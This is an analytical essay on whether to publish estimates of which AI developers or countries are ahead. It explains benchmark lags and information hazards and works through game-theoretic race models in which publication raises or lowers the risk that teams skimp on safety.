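# Whether to Publish Estimates of Who Is Ahead in AI

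## What estimates of relative AI standing are

A standing estimate is a published figure for how far one AI developer or country is ahead of or behind another. Most compare the United States with China, or companies that keep their models private with developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The estimates are usually based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks in subjects such as coding, mathematics and science that every model attempts under similar conditions.

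Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a running estimate of how many months Chinese models have trailed American ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, evaluates Chinese models against American ones. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government evaluator, includes a figure for how far openly available models trail proprietary ones. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence compares the best American and Chinese models in its yearly AI Index Report. Artificial Analysis, a private evaluator, ranks models by a weighted index of benchmarks. Independent writers also make estimates. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) recalculated the American lead from both Epoch AI's scores and Artificial Analysis's.

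Outsiders can mostly test only what developers have released, so these figures describe the public frontier, meaning the most capable released models. The frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence, may be some way ahead.

### Score difference, lag and rank

A standing estimate can take the form of a score difference, a lag in months or a rank. All of them can come from the same data. Suppose three invented developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, release models that score as follows on a 100-point benchmark:

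| Release date | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 50 | – | – |
| 1 April | 58 | 50 | 45 |
| 1 July | 66 | – | – |
| 1 October | 74 | 62 | 60 |

On 1 October Birch scores 62, which is 12 points behind Alder and second of three. Alder scored 58 in April and 66 in July. If it improved steadily in between, it reached 62 around the middle of May, which puts Birch about four and a half months behind.

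These are all correct, but they can give readers different impressions. Birch also ranked second in April, so the ranking alone shows no change, although the score difference has grown from 8 points to 12 and the lag from three months to four and a half. If Cedar had scored 63, Birch would have dropped to third without losing any ground to Alder. Score differences depend on the benchmark, so a 12-point gap cannot occur on an easy one where everybody scores above 95. A lag is measured in months, which everyone understands, but it depends on how fast the leader improves. If Alder had been improving half as fast, the same 12 points would amount to nine months.

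The estimate also depends on the assumption of steady progress, although progress comes in jumps as models are released. scaling01 describes three ways to handle this. An analyst can count from the leader's last release below the follower's score (April, which gives six months), count from the leader's first release above that score (July, which gives three months), or fit a trend line to each side and measure the distance between the lines. scaling01 prefers trend lines but concedes that they hide sudden breaks in the trend. The choice of which abilities to count also affects the estimate, since a developer can catch up in coding and stay well behind in other areas.

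### Looking backward and looking forward

The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, which for Birch is four and a half months. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current position. Birch gained 12 points in the six months to October, and at that rate it will reach Alder's 74 in another six months.

When each side's score rises at a constant pace, the backward-looking lag is the score difference divided by the leader's pace, and the forward-looking lag is the same difference divided by the follower's pace. The two lags are equal only if both sides improve at the same pace. A reader who sees that Birch is four and a half months behind and concludes that Birch will have Alder's present abilities in four and a half months will be wrong by six weeks.

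That is the mild version of the error, because the six months is itself a guess. If Birch opens a new data centre and gains three points a month, it needs four months; if it runs short of chips and gains one, it needs a year. scaling01 lists computing power, talent and the help that new AI gives to AI research among the things one has to assume. The backward-looking lag is a measurement, with the errors that measurements have, while the forward-looking lag is a forecast. UK AISI explicitly tells readers not to treat its trends report as one. (Neither lag is the time until Birch overtakes Alder, which will have moved on in the meantime and, at the paces in the example, will never be caught.)

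### The case for publishing

Legislators who fund domestic AI, and officials who decide which chips a rival country may buy, have to act on some belief about how far behind the rival is. If nobody publishes a tested figure, they will base that belief on something else, perhaps a company's launch announcement. The US government has asked for such figures. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier Chinese models, and CAISI's tasks also include assessing the state of international AI competition. This is evidence that officials want estimates, but not that an estimate has ever changed a budget or an export rule.

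If the best private model can find security holes in hospital software, its developer can watch who uses it and refuse some requests. Once an open-weight model has the same skill, anyone can run it without those controls. The people who maintain the software want to know roughly how long they have before that happens. This is the forward-looking lag, but published estimates usually give the backward-looking one.

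Companies choosing an AI supplier can use some comparisons directly. For example, CAISI (2026) compared the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found that the DeepSeek model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks.

Published estimates also let outsiders check what interested parties claim. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with American models that were then two months old. CAISI tested the model on benchmarks it had committed to in advance, some of them non-public, and placed it considerably further behind. Governments are interested parties too. When CAISI released an earlier evaluation in September 2025, Howard Lutnick, who as Commerce Secretary heads the department that houses it, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." Readers who doubt his claim can compare it with estimates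 from Epoch AI or Stanford, which they couldn't do if only governments published estimates.

### Two warnings

The critics have two separate worries, and it is easy to run them together.

One claim is that near-parity causes racing. Near-parity is a reported gap so small that either side could soon lead, and racing means giving up safety work or caution to finish ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which, once every team knows where the others stand, the leading team takes more risks the closer its nearest rival is. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) later found conditions under which the same knowledge makes a race safer.

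The other worry is that a visible gap causes a catch-up push, in which one side spends more money, makes more effort or takes more risk because a report has placed it behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game in which participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead.

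Each of the two warnings needs its own evidence, because proof that close rivals cut corners doesn't show that distant ones do, or the reverse. Together, the warnings seem to imply that no estimate is safe to publish, since a small gap would start a race and a large one would push those behind to catch up. That combined argument is also missing a step, which is easier to see after a look at how true information can do harm.

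### How true information can do harm

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gave the general idea its name. An information hazard is a risk of harm from the spread of true information. (False estimates do damage as well, but that needs no special theory.)

Someone who decides alone faces no such hazard on average, provided that the information is free and the person reasons well. I. J. Good proved this in 1967, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces a forerunner of the argument to a 1931 paper by a Polish logician. For example, a company choosing between two AI models might think there is a 60% chance that model A suits its work better. If the right choice is worth 10 to the company and the wrong choice nothing, it can expect 6 from picking A straight away. If it first reads a free comparison that is right 80% of the time, it will follow the comparison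 and can expect 8. If the comparison is right only 55% of the time, it is too weak to change the company's choice, so the company picks A and still expects 6.

The general proof is short. Write f(j,k) for the payoff of act j when the evidence turns out to be k, weighted by the probabilities. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k).

The left side is the value of looking first and then choosing the best act for each possible result, and the right side is the value of choosing one act in advance. The left side can't be smaller, because a person who looks first can still choose that same act whatever the result.

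All this assumes that nobody else changes their behaviour because the person looked, but rivals do. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the point with two firms that make the same product. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output, and production costs nothing. If the firms choose their output at the same moment, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If the first firm knows that the second will see its output before choosing, it makes 6. The second firm's best reply is then to make 3, which earns it 9. It has learned something true, for free, and has lost almost half its profit. It can't credibly promise to ignore what it sees, because with 6 units already on the market, sticking to 4 would earn it only 8.

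In that case one firm's loss is partly the other's gain. Both sides can also lose, as in Bostrom's example of two players who cooperate round after round because neither knows when the game will end. If both learn the number of rounds, each has a reason to cheat in the last one, and therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

This doesn't mean that rivals should generally prefer to know less. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that in almost any game, if there are no restrictions on how the information can change, some small change leaves a player less informed and better off. But in their noisy version of the two-firm game, a little more information hurt the second firm at some noise levels and helped it at others. The theory shows that more information can hurt a player, but whether it does depends on the payoffs, which nobody has specified for AI.

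*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) describes identical traders who hold claims to corn before a harvest that may be good or bad. A trader who secretly learns which it will be can make a large profit. If everyone learns it, prices adjust, everyone ends up holding what they held before, and the community gains nothing. If people can also invest, the information can benefit the community, because they can use their corn in ways that suit the coming harvest. Likewise, an estimate of AI standing has this kind of value to the public only when it improves a decision, such as how soon to patch the hospital's software.

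Even if both warnings are right about how people react to an estimate, they don't show whether publishing one raises or lowers the risk of a disaster, because neither gives the risk when nobody publishes. Suppose two rivals think the distance between them is equally likely to be small or large. Say the risk is 30% if both know the distance is small, because they race, and 20% if both know it is large, because the one behind takes chances. An accurate estimate then leads to an average risk of 25%. Publication does harm if the risk without it is 15% because uncertainty keeps both sides cautious, but it helps if that risk is 28% because each side fears that the other is about to pull ahead.

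### What publication adds

So the test to apply to any particular estimate is what it adds to what rivals already know.

Rival laboratories will often learn little from a published estimate, because they can download open-weight models, read the scores that developers publish, and run many of the same benchmarks themselves. They may learn more from a figure for an unreleased model, since they may have had only rumours about it before.

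Ministers and the public do not run benchmarks, so an estimate may well be news to them, and it will reach them. On 14 April 2026, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported the Stanford result to readers of a Chinese business outlet. This coverage does not show whether anyone with a say over Chinese AI spending learned something from the result, which is what matters for the warnings.

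Publishing an estimate can have an effect even when it contains no new facts. Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for the risk of making a known fact more prominent, and "recognition hazard" for the risk that people will have to acknowledge something they all privately know. For example, two governments might each know that a race is close but do nothing rash about it until they have to respond to a headline. Bostrom presents these hazards as possibilities and does not assess how common or serious they are.

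The same test applies to the benefits. CAISI and UK AISI could brief their governments in private. To the extent that officials would get the figures anyway, the benefit of publishing them goes to everyone else, such as companies choosing a model, a hospital's software team, and anyone who wants to check what a minister has said.

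## A 2013 race model in which information raises risk

Armstrong and colleagues modeled the worry about near-parity mathematically in a 2013 paper. The abstract states that danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. But in the paper's formulas, a race is safer under some conditions when every team knows all teams' capabilities than when each knows only its own.

### The rules of the race

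In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which stands for talent, money and whatever else makes a team fast. Each team's capability is random and independent of the others', with every value from 0 to a maximum μ equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.

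The winner's AI works with probability s, where s is the winner's safety. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for all the teams. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which extends the model, gives the example of e = 0.4, where a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster.

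Full safety lowers a team's score by one point, so μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Almost any team can beat almost any other by being a little more reckless if μ is 0.1, but if μ is 10, dropping every precaution seldom changes who wins.

Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others pick, which makes the outcome a Nash equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues then vary what the teams know when they choose.

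### No information

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, then all teams are in the same position, so they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n.

Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth se to it, because winning pays s on average and losing to an equally careful rival pays s(1 − e). But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and those wins have become riskier by ε. The gain is εse/μ and the loss is ε/n, and they balance when

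s = μ/(en).

If that comes to more than 1, every team chooses full safety.

### Private information

Under private information, each team knows its own capability, x, but only the range of possible capabilities for the others. Strong teams can take more safety precautions because they will probably win anyway.

With two teams, the calculation goes as follows. A slightly stronger rival also takes slightly more safety, so scores rise with capability at the rate 1 − s′, where s′ is how fast safety rises with capability. A team that lowers its safety by ε therefore overtakes rivals up to ε/(1 − s′) stronger than itself. The chance that its rival falls in that narrow band is ε/((1 − s′)μ), and overtaking is again worth se. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the races it would have won anyway, which have probability x/μ. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives se/(1 − s′) = x, and the solution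 is

s = x/(1 + e).

For n teams the divisor becomes en − e + 1. As before, safety stops at 1.

### Public information

When everyone knows every capability, the only thing that matters is the lead of the strongest team over the next one, written Δ.

Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the second team has to go just below s − Δ, and winning at that level pays it about s − Δ. Staying behind pays s(1 − e). Overtaking isn't worth the danger as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which means as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader takes as much safety as it can without making it worthwhile for the second team to pass, so

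s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e.

When e = 1, defeat is as bad as disaster for the second team, so it drops all its precautions. The leader can then stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. If a report reveals a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety level is 0.1 and the risk of disaster is 90%. If the report reveals a lead of 0.8, the risk is 20%.

### What the averages come to

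To get the overall risk, one averages over all the capabilities that the teams might turn out to have. These are the results for several combinations:

| Teams | μ | e | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0% | 13% | 12% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

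With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, publication raises the risk from 33% to 42%. It makes close races more dangerous and wide ones safer, but in this example a cap on safety limits the gain in wide races. The stronger of two random teams has an average capability of 4/3. Under private information, its safety is half its capability, or 2/3 on average, which leaves a risk of 1/3. Under public information, its safety equals its lead, which also averages 2/3, so the risk would be the same if safety had no upper limit. But safety can't exceed 1, and the lead does in a quarter of races, so the cap lowers average safety from 8/12 to 7/12.

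With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, publication lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. Under private information even a team with the highest possible capability chooses a safety of only 0.67, because it doesn't know how close behind its rival is. Under public information a lead of 0.5 is enough for full safety, and a quarter of races have one. The teams in those races can relax, which secrecy would never have let them do. (The public figure is 42% in both examples because, for a given number of teams, it depends only on the ratio of μ to e.)

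Raising μ from 2 to 4 cuts the private risk to a quarter but the public risk only to about half. Under private information, a disaster requires a weak winner, which is possible only if every team is weak, whereas under public information two strong teams that happen to be close are enough.

The fifth row is relevant because it models five teams, and more than two companies are building frontier AI. Publication adds about half a percentage point to the risk in that row. The increase is small because, with so many competitors, teams take few precautions whether or not they know the standings.

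Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that public information can be safer when μ and enmity are low. Later readers have tended to repeat the abstract without this exception. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, cites the model as one in which transparency about capabilities makes the race worse on average, even if it reveals nothing that helps anyone build AI. That holds when enmity is high, but not in the second row of the table. Bostrom's own view is milder. He says openness about capabilities has a "mixed effect", since it also helps society to oversee AI and adapt to it.

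### One report and a policy of reporting

The figures in the table are averages over many possible races, so they suit someone deciding whether regular public estimates should exist at all. An analyst who has finished an estimate already knows roughly what the lead is, and the calculation gives different results in that case.

With two teams again, and with μ = 2 and e = 1, the risk averages about 48% when the lead is 0.1 and the teams know only their own capabilities. If the analyst finds and publishes that lead, the risk rises to 90%. Publishing a lead of 0.8 lowers the risk from 30% to 20%. Publishing raises the risk when the lead is below two thirds and lowers it when the lead is larger, as it is in about 44% of races.

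Reporting that a race is close can raise the risk even when a policy of reporting lowers it on average. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, publication lowers the average risk, as the table shows, but when the lead is 0.1, it raises the risk from about 63% to 80%.

Publishing only the estimates that show a wide gap could work once or twice, but teams that noticed the habit would infer from silence that the gap was narrow, and would race anyway. An analyst with a known policy therefore has to accept the risk from reports of narrow gaps to get the benefit of reports of wide ones, or else publish nothing.

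An analyst can't use these results to decide what to do with a real estimate. Estimates of who is ahead come in months or benchmark points, and there is no standard way to convert those into Δ. A six-month gap might be a Δ of 0.1 or 0.8, depending on how much speed a follower could gain by skimping on safety.

### What developers already know

Ignorance produces the column of zeros in the table only if teams know neither their own capabilities nor anyone else's. That assumption was defensible in 2013. Armstrong and colleagues argued that AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would succeed, so in effect they didn't know how capable they were.

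Developers now know much more about themselves. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes how the company can forecast a model's strength from its pretraining loss, which measures how well the model has learned to compress text in the first stage of training. Kaplan adds that companies rarely share such data. This is starting to change, as Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI have both recently published their loss curves. Companies guard other evidence more closely. When the evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI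 developers."

Laboratories know their own results whether or not anyone publishes estimates of who is ahead, so their situation is close to private information. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, also call private information the more realistic case for secretive races and treat the no-information case as a lower bound on what a state could know. The relevant comparison for publishing estimates is therefore between private and public information.

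Even that comparison overstates the effect of publishing an estimate, because publication in the model takes teams from knowing nothing about their particular rivals to knowing everything.

### A winner by a hair

In the model, the team with the highest score is certain to win, however small its margin. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 blog post written partly with Nuño Sempere, explains that much of the danger in *Racing to the Precipice* comes from this rule. If two teams are level and each can see the other's choice, either can go from losing to winning by giving up a tiny amount of safety. The post compares the payoffs to a cliff: a tiny extra risk brings a large jump in the chance of winning, so it is always worth taking.

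When a team is unsure of its rival's capability, a small cut in safety raises its chance of winning only slightly, instead of causing a sudden jump. Luck has the same effect, even when the team knows its rival's capability exactly. If luck plays a large part in real races, it already provides most of this effect, and secrecy adds less. In a model by Emery and colleagues that includes this kind of luck, public information was more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness was high, meaning that a small lead in performance almost settled who won.

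### No way to catch up

Each team's capability is fixed in the model, so a team that learns it is behind can't hire more people, buy more chips or ask its government for money. It can only take fewer precautions, which isn't worth it if the gap is wide enough.

The model therefore has no bearing on catch-up pushes, although a careless reader could take it as evidence against them. In the public case with two teams, the second team's safety is 1 − e times the leader's, where e is enmity. When enmity is below 1, a wider gap makes both the leader and the team behind more careful. This result follows from the model's rules and isn't a finding about how losing teams behave.

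In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster. At e = 1, the second team takes no precautions, no matter how far behind it is, but this adds no risk because that team never finishes. A real company that has fallen behind may release a product anyway.

### Secrecy and trust

In *A model of AI development*, a 2013 online discussion, one reader looked forward to citing the paper whenever people complained that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, was too secretive. Another objected that the model accounts for what a company saves by skimping on safety but not for the damage to its reputation, and suggested that authors can get the outcome they want by choosing which factors to include.

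Armstrong and colleagues were more guarded. They suggest that teams could keep what they know secret when capability or enmity is high, but they warn in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust and make agreements harder to reach. The footnote deserves more weight than it has had, because trust affects enmity, and enmity has a large effect on risk in their formulas. With two teams and μ = 2, publication raises the risk from 33% to 42% if enmity stays at 1. If openness also lowered enmity to about 0.76, the risk would return to 33%, and any further fall in enmity would leave the teams safer than they were under secrecy. But publishing a league table may not make rivals trust each other more, and it might well make them trust each other less.

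Teams can also reduce enmity by contract. Bova and colleagues consider every team pledging to give away part of its profits if it wins. Suppose each team promises 80% to causes that all the teams value three quarters as much as their own victory. Losing is then much less bad for a team, and an enmity of 1 has the same effect as an enmity of 0.25. The fourth row of the table shows this case, with a risk of 13% under private information and 12% under public information. The choice between secrecy and openness hardly matters compared with the pledge. Bova and colleagues also found that firms would rarely want to leave such a pledge after learning where everyone stood, so publication need not undo it.

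Looser agreements are impossible in the 2013 model because each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can adjust their speed continuously. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold that rises at a steady pace. If the danger is great enough, the firms can hold each other to that pace without a contract, because each knows that the other will respond if it speeds up. This is harder when a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys its models. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival finds out, which makes speeding up more tempting.

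Here secrecy increases the danger, but the remedy differs somewhat from the kind of publication this report considers. A ranking of released models doesn't shorten the delay, because the rival needs to see progress inside the laboratory.

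## Race models in which publication can lower risk

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of that model but let luck affect the result, and they conclude that publication makes a race safer unless even a small lead almost guarantees a win. Their reasoning about luck is sound, but their comparison of secrecy with publication relies on an incorrect formula.

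### Adding luck to the race

Two states compete to build a dangerous technology under the rules of the 2013 model, with one difference. A state whose performance (capability minus safety) is d higher than its rival's wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−md)),

where m is decisiveness. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time at m = 1, 73% at m = 10 and almost always at m = 100. (A lead of 1 is as much as a state could gain by dropping every precaution.) As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the 2013 model returns.

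If a state's chance of winning is P, cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε raises that chance by εmP(1 − P). The gain is largest in an even race, where it is εm/4. When luck matters a lot, m is small, so even a state that is level with its rival gains little by cutting safety.

When neither state knows any capability, including its own, the 2013 calculation still works once g, the average rise in the chance of winning per unit of safety given up, replaces 1/μ. With e for enmity, as before, both states choose

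s = 1/(2eg), or 1 if that is larger than 1.

With μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues use in their main example, the risk of disaster is 20% without luck and 5% at m = 6.

When both states know both capabilities, each compares the same gain and cost at the actual lead. For the leader, winning instead of losing is worth its own safety minus (1 − e) times the follower's. Setting gain equal to cost for each side gives

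s₁ − (1 − e)s₂ = 1/(m(1 − P)) for the leader, and

s₂ − (1 − e)s₁ = 1/(mP) for the follower,

with safety again capped at 1. In a tie, both equations reduce to s = 2/(me). The risks below follow from these equations when e = 1:

| Decisiveness | Capabilities equal | Leader ahead by 0.5 | Leader ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2 | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| m = 4 | 50% | 39% | 15% |
| m = 10 | 80% | 58% | 18% |
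| m = 100 | 98% | 54% | 5% |
| No luck | 100% | 50% | 0% |

Luck makes ties much safer, but it makes wide gaps more dangerous because the weaker state takes few precautions and sometimes wins. At m = 4, the follower's safety falls from 0.5 in a tie to 0.32 when it is a full point behind, because it will probably lose anyway and has little to lose by taking risks. At m = 2, only gaps carry any risk, which is the opposite of the warning about near parity.

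### Where the curves cross

Under private information, Emery-Xu and colleagues give the safety of a state with capability x as

s(x) = ∫ F(c)ᵉ dc / F(x)ᵉ, or 1 if that is larger,

where the integral runs up to x and F(x) is the chance that such a state beats a randomly chosen rival if both are equally careful.

With μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues' curves for public and private information cross at m = 6. Public information is riskier than private information above that value and safer below it. They explain this by two opposed effects of publication. Rivals who learn that they are close may cut safety to get ahead, while those who learn that they are far apart may take fewer risks. As luck matters more, close rivals gain less by cutting corners and quickly become more careful. Under private information, a weak state never learns that it is hopelessly behind, so it keeps taking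 risks. In a summary for a general audience, they write more bluntly that there is "no information hazard unless the race is highly decisive."

The private-information formula is wrong whenever luck plays a part, though, as a hand calculation shows. At m = 6, the formula gives a safety of 0.85 for a state with the highest possible capability. If its rival also follows the formula, the state wins about 83% of the time and gets an average payoff of 0.71. If it chooses 0.93 instead, it wins only 76% of the time, but its wins are safer and its average payoff rises to 0.72. The formula therefore isn't an equilibrium, because the state can gain by departing from it.

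Strong states take more precautions, so states differ less in performance than in capability. The formula's mistake is to shrink luck, in effect, by the same proportion, so it overstates how much a state gains by cutting safety.

Solving the private case numerically gives a risk of about 33% at m = 6, where the formula gives 43%. The public risk is about 44%, so publication raises the risk by around 11 points where the published curves cross. At m = 3, the risk is roughly 12% under private information and 18% under public information. Publication also raises the risk with μ = 1 and e = 0.5, where it lowered the risk in the 2013 model. With luck included, the risk at m = 6 is roughly 10% under private information and 20% under public information.

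Luck and ignorance about the rival both make the result of a race uncertain, so a state that faces both can't count on a small cut in safety to change the result. Publication removes the ignorance and leaves only the luck. A state that then knows it is level with its rival has the most to gain from cutting safety.

In this model, the harm from reporting near-parity shrinks as luck matters more, and can vanish. The model doesn't show that publication is safer in moderately decisive races. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including their own.

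Their historical cases suggest a better argument for publication, which is that it can correct false beliefs. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built them in a hurry. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. An accurate public figure might have slowed that race. The model leaves out this benefit because its states are never mistaken in this way. They may not know how strong a rival is, but they know exactly how likely each possibility is.

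### Enmity and the loser's precautions

Higher enmity never makes the states more careful, whatever they know, and it can make them much less careful. Under the tie formula with m = 4, two equally capable states choose full safety if enmity (e) is 0.5, but a safety of 0.5 if it is 1.

Enmity in this sense depends on the technology as well as the relationship between the rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that even bitter rivals are unlikely to cut many corners on safety over a new fighter jet, because they would lose little by coming second. If readers believe a report that describes AI as a contest for lasting supremacy, that description could therefore do more harm than the report's estimate of who is ahead.

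They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The winner's precautions now count for a share γ of overall safety and the loser's for the rest. Risk rises as the loser's share grows. Each state's precautions reduce only its own performance, but part of the benefit goes to its rival, so each state takes fewer. If neither state knows its capability and e = 1, an equal split halves the safety that each would otherwise choose (before the cap at 1). Under this assumption, a report that makes the loser less careful adds to the danger even if the loser never catches up.

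### When effort depends on the gap

Economists who study patent races usually let firms decide how hard to work, and leave safety out.

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that the leader works harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap closes. When a follower is far behind, spending more adds little to its chance of winning. If AI developers behave this way, a report of a wide gap leads the follower to ease off rather than push to catch up, while a report of near-parity speeds everyone up. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) reached much the same result for a two-stage race.

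How much a trailing firm eases off depends on whether it can still take the lead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* describes conditions under which a firm with an arbitrarily small head start drives its rival out of the race, because the rival can see that it will never overtake. If the trailing firm has a chance to jump ahead, it competes hard.

Laboratory tests have given these models mixed support. Zizzo (2002) ran a patent race based on Harris and Vickers's *Racing with uncertainty* and found that leaders didn't invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found that average effort was highest when players were tied, as the theory predicts.

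In *Designing Dynamic Contests*, Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir study when a contest's organizer should reveal who is ahead. Two competitors must complete stage A and then stage B, but stage A may be impossible. Learning that a rival has finished stage A encourages the competitor who is behind, because it shows that the stage can be done, but also discourages them, because it shows that the rival is ahead.

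The discouraging effect can be large. Suppose each stage takes a year of full effort on average, a year's effort costs 1, and nobody discounts the future. A leader with only stage B left will carry on for any prize above 1. The laggard expects to spend 1 on reaching stage B, and once there it has only an even chance of finishing first. It carries on only if the prize is at least 3.

Bimpikis and colleagues found that the organiser often does best with a silent period, revealing nothing until a date fixed in advance, because silence keeps both competitors working. With a live leaderboard, when nobody knows whether stage A is possible, every day without news makes both competitors more pessimistic. When the goal is certainly possible, a laggard quits as soon as the leaderboard shows that the leader has moved on.

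A contest organiser wants as much effort as possible, but a publisher worried about a race may want less, so the ways a leaderboard discourages effort could be advantages. However, a report that a leader has done something others had thought impossible can prompt rivals to try to catch up. In AI, rivals will usually learn this from the developer's own launch announcement before anyone publishes an estimate of the gap.

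Mostagir, Chen and Yeckehzaare tested this theory in *Information Provision in Dynamic Contests*, using puzzles in which players had to fit valuable items into a bag of limited capacity. Players who learned that they were behind tended to quit, and there was no sign of the encouraging effect. But players who quit could take an outside option. A government that thinks its security depends on AI has no comparable option, so it may be much slower to give up.

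Other models do predict that firms that are behind will work harder to catch up. Bimpikis and colleagues cite a 2004 model by Hörner in which firms work hardest when they are far ahead, to make the lead last, and when they are far enough behind to fear that they will soon be unable to catch up.

### Hostile followers

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models a race in which the follower tries to catch up by taking extra risk. Two states gradually learn about a technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a cautious version or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The follower knows too little to build a cautious version that works, so it must either wait or gamble on the most powerful one.

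Their results depend on enmity and on how well the less advanced version works. Suppose a disaster gives each side a payoff of −1 and losing the race gives a payoff of −e. Each attempt with the less advanced version ends the race with probability p, and causes a disaster with probability δ if the state knows enough to deploy it cautiously. If two tied states both wait until the technology is perfected, each has an even chance of losing, so its average payoff is −e/2. If one of them keeps deploying the less advanced version cautiously, and learning is slow, the race eventually ends in disaster with probability δ/p. Deploying is better than waiting when ep is greater than 2δ.

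The follower needs a stronger reason to deploy than tied states do, because its attempts are more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues show that, for a range of other conditions, this creates a second, higher threshold for ep. Below the lower threshold, there is no risk in either case. Between the two, tied states would deploy but the follower waits, so a tie is riskier than a gap. Above the higher threshold, the follower deploys too, and a gap is riskier than a tie.

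They compare this to runners near the end of a race. Someone far behind accepts defeat, and runners who are level don't need to cheat if they are likely to be caught. The runner to worry about is slightly behind and can win only by taking a shortcut.

A reported gap is therefore most dangerous when the follower is hostile and its existing technology is good enough to win. Both sides always know the gap in this model, so the model can't be used to compare publication with secrecy. But it suggests that an estimate of a moderate gap deserves as much caution as an estimate of near-parity.

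In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that choose whether to race towards superintelligence, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause. Near parity, both race unless they consider a catastrophe bad enough to outweigh the prize. A wider gap doesn't remove the danger, because under some conditions the leader pauses and its caution gives the laggard an opening to race. Moderate uncertainty about whether either side can win makes pausing more attractive, much as low decisiveness does in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

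The predictions differ mainly because the models assume different prospects for the laggard. It slackens or quits if it has little hope of winning and could tolerate losing, but pushes harder or takes more risks if it can still get in front or if losing would be terrible. A single figure for the gap isn't enough to infer which of these situations a laggard believes it is in.

### How decisive is AI?

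The best evidence for low decisiveness is that the leader keeps changing. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led its index of AI capabilities for about a year after March 2023, and no model since has led for as long. The Decoder, a news site, reported from the same data that the lead had changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the typical model led for about seven weeks. A company that is a few weeks ahead today may not be ahead next year.

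Epoch AI notes that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has come from the United States. This could mean that small leads between countries last, or just that the American lead has never been small. The record includes no period in which another country was level with the United States, so it isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

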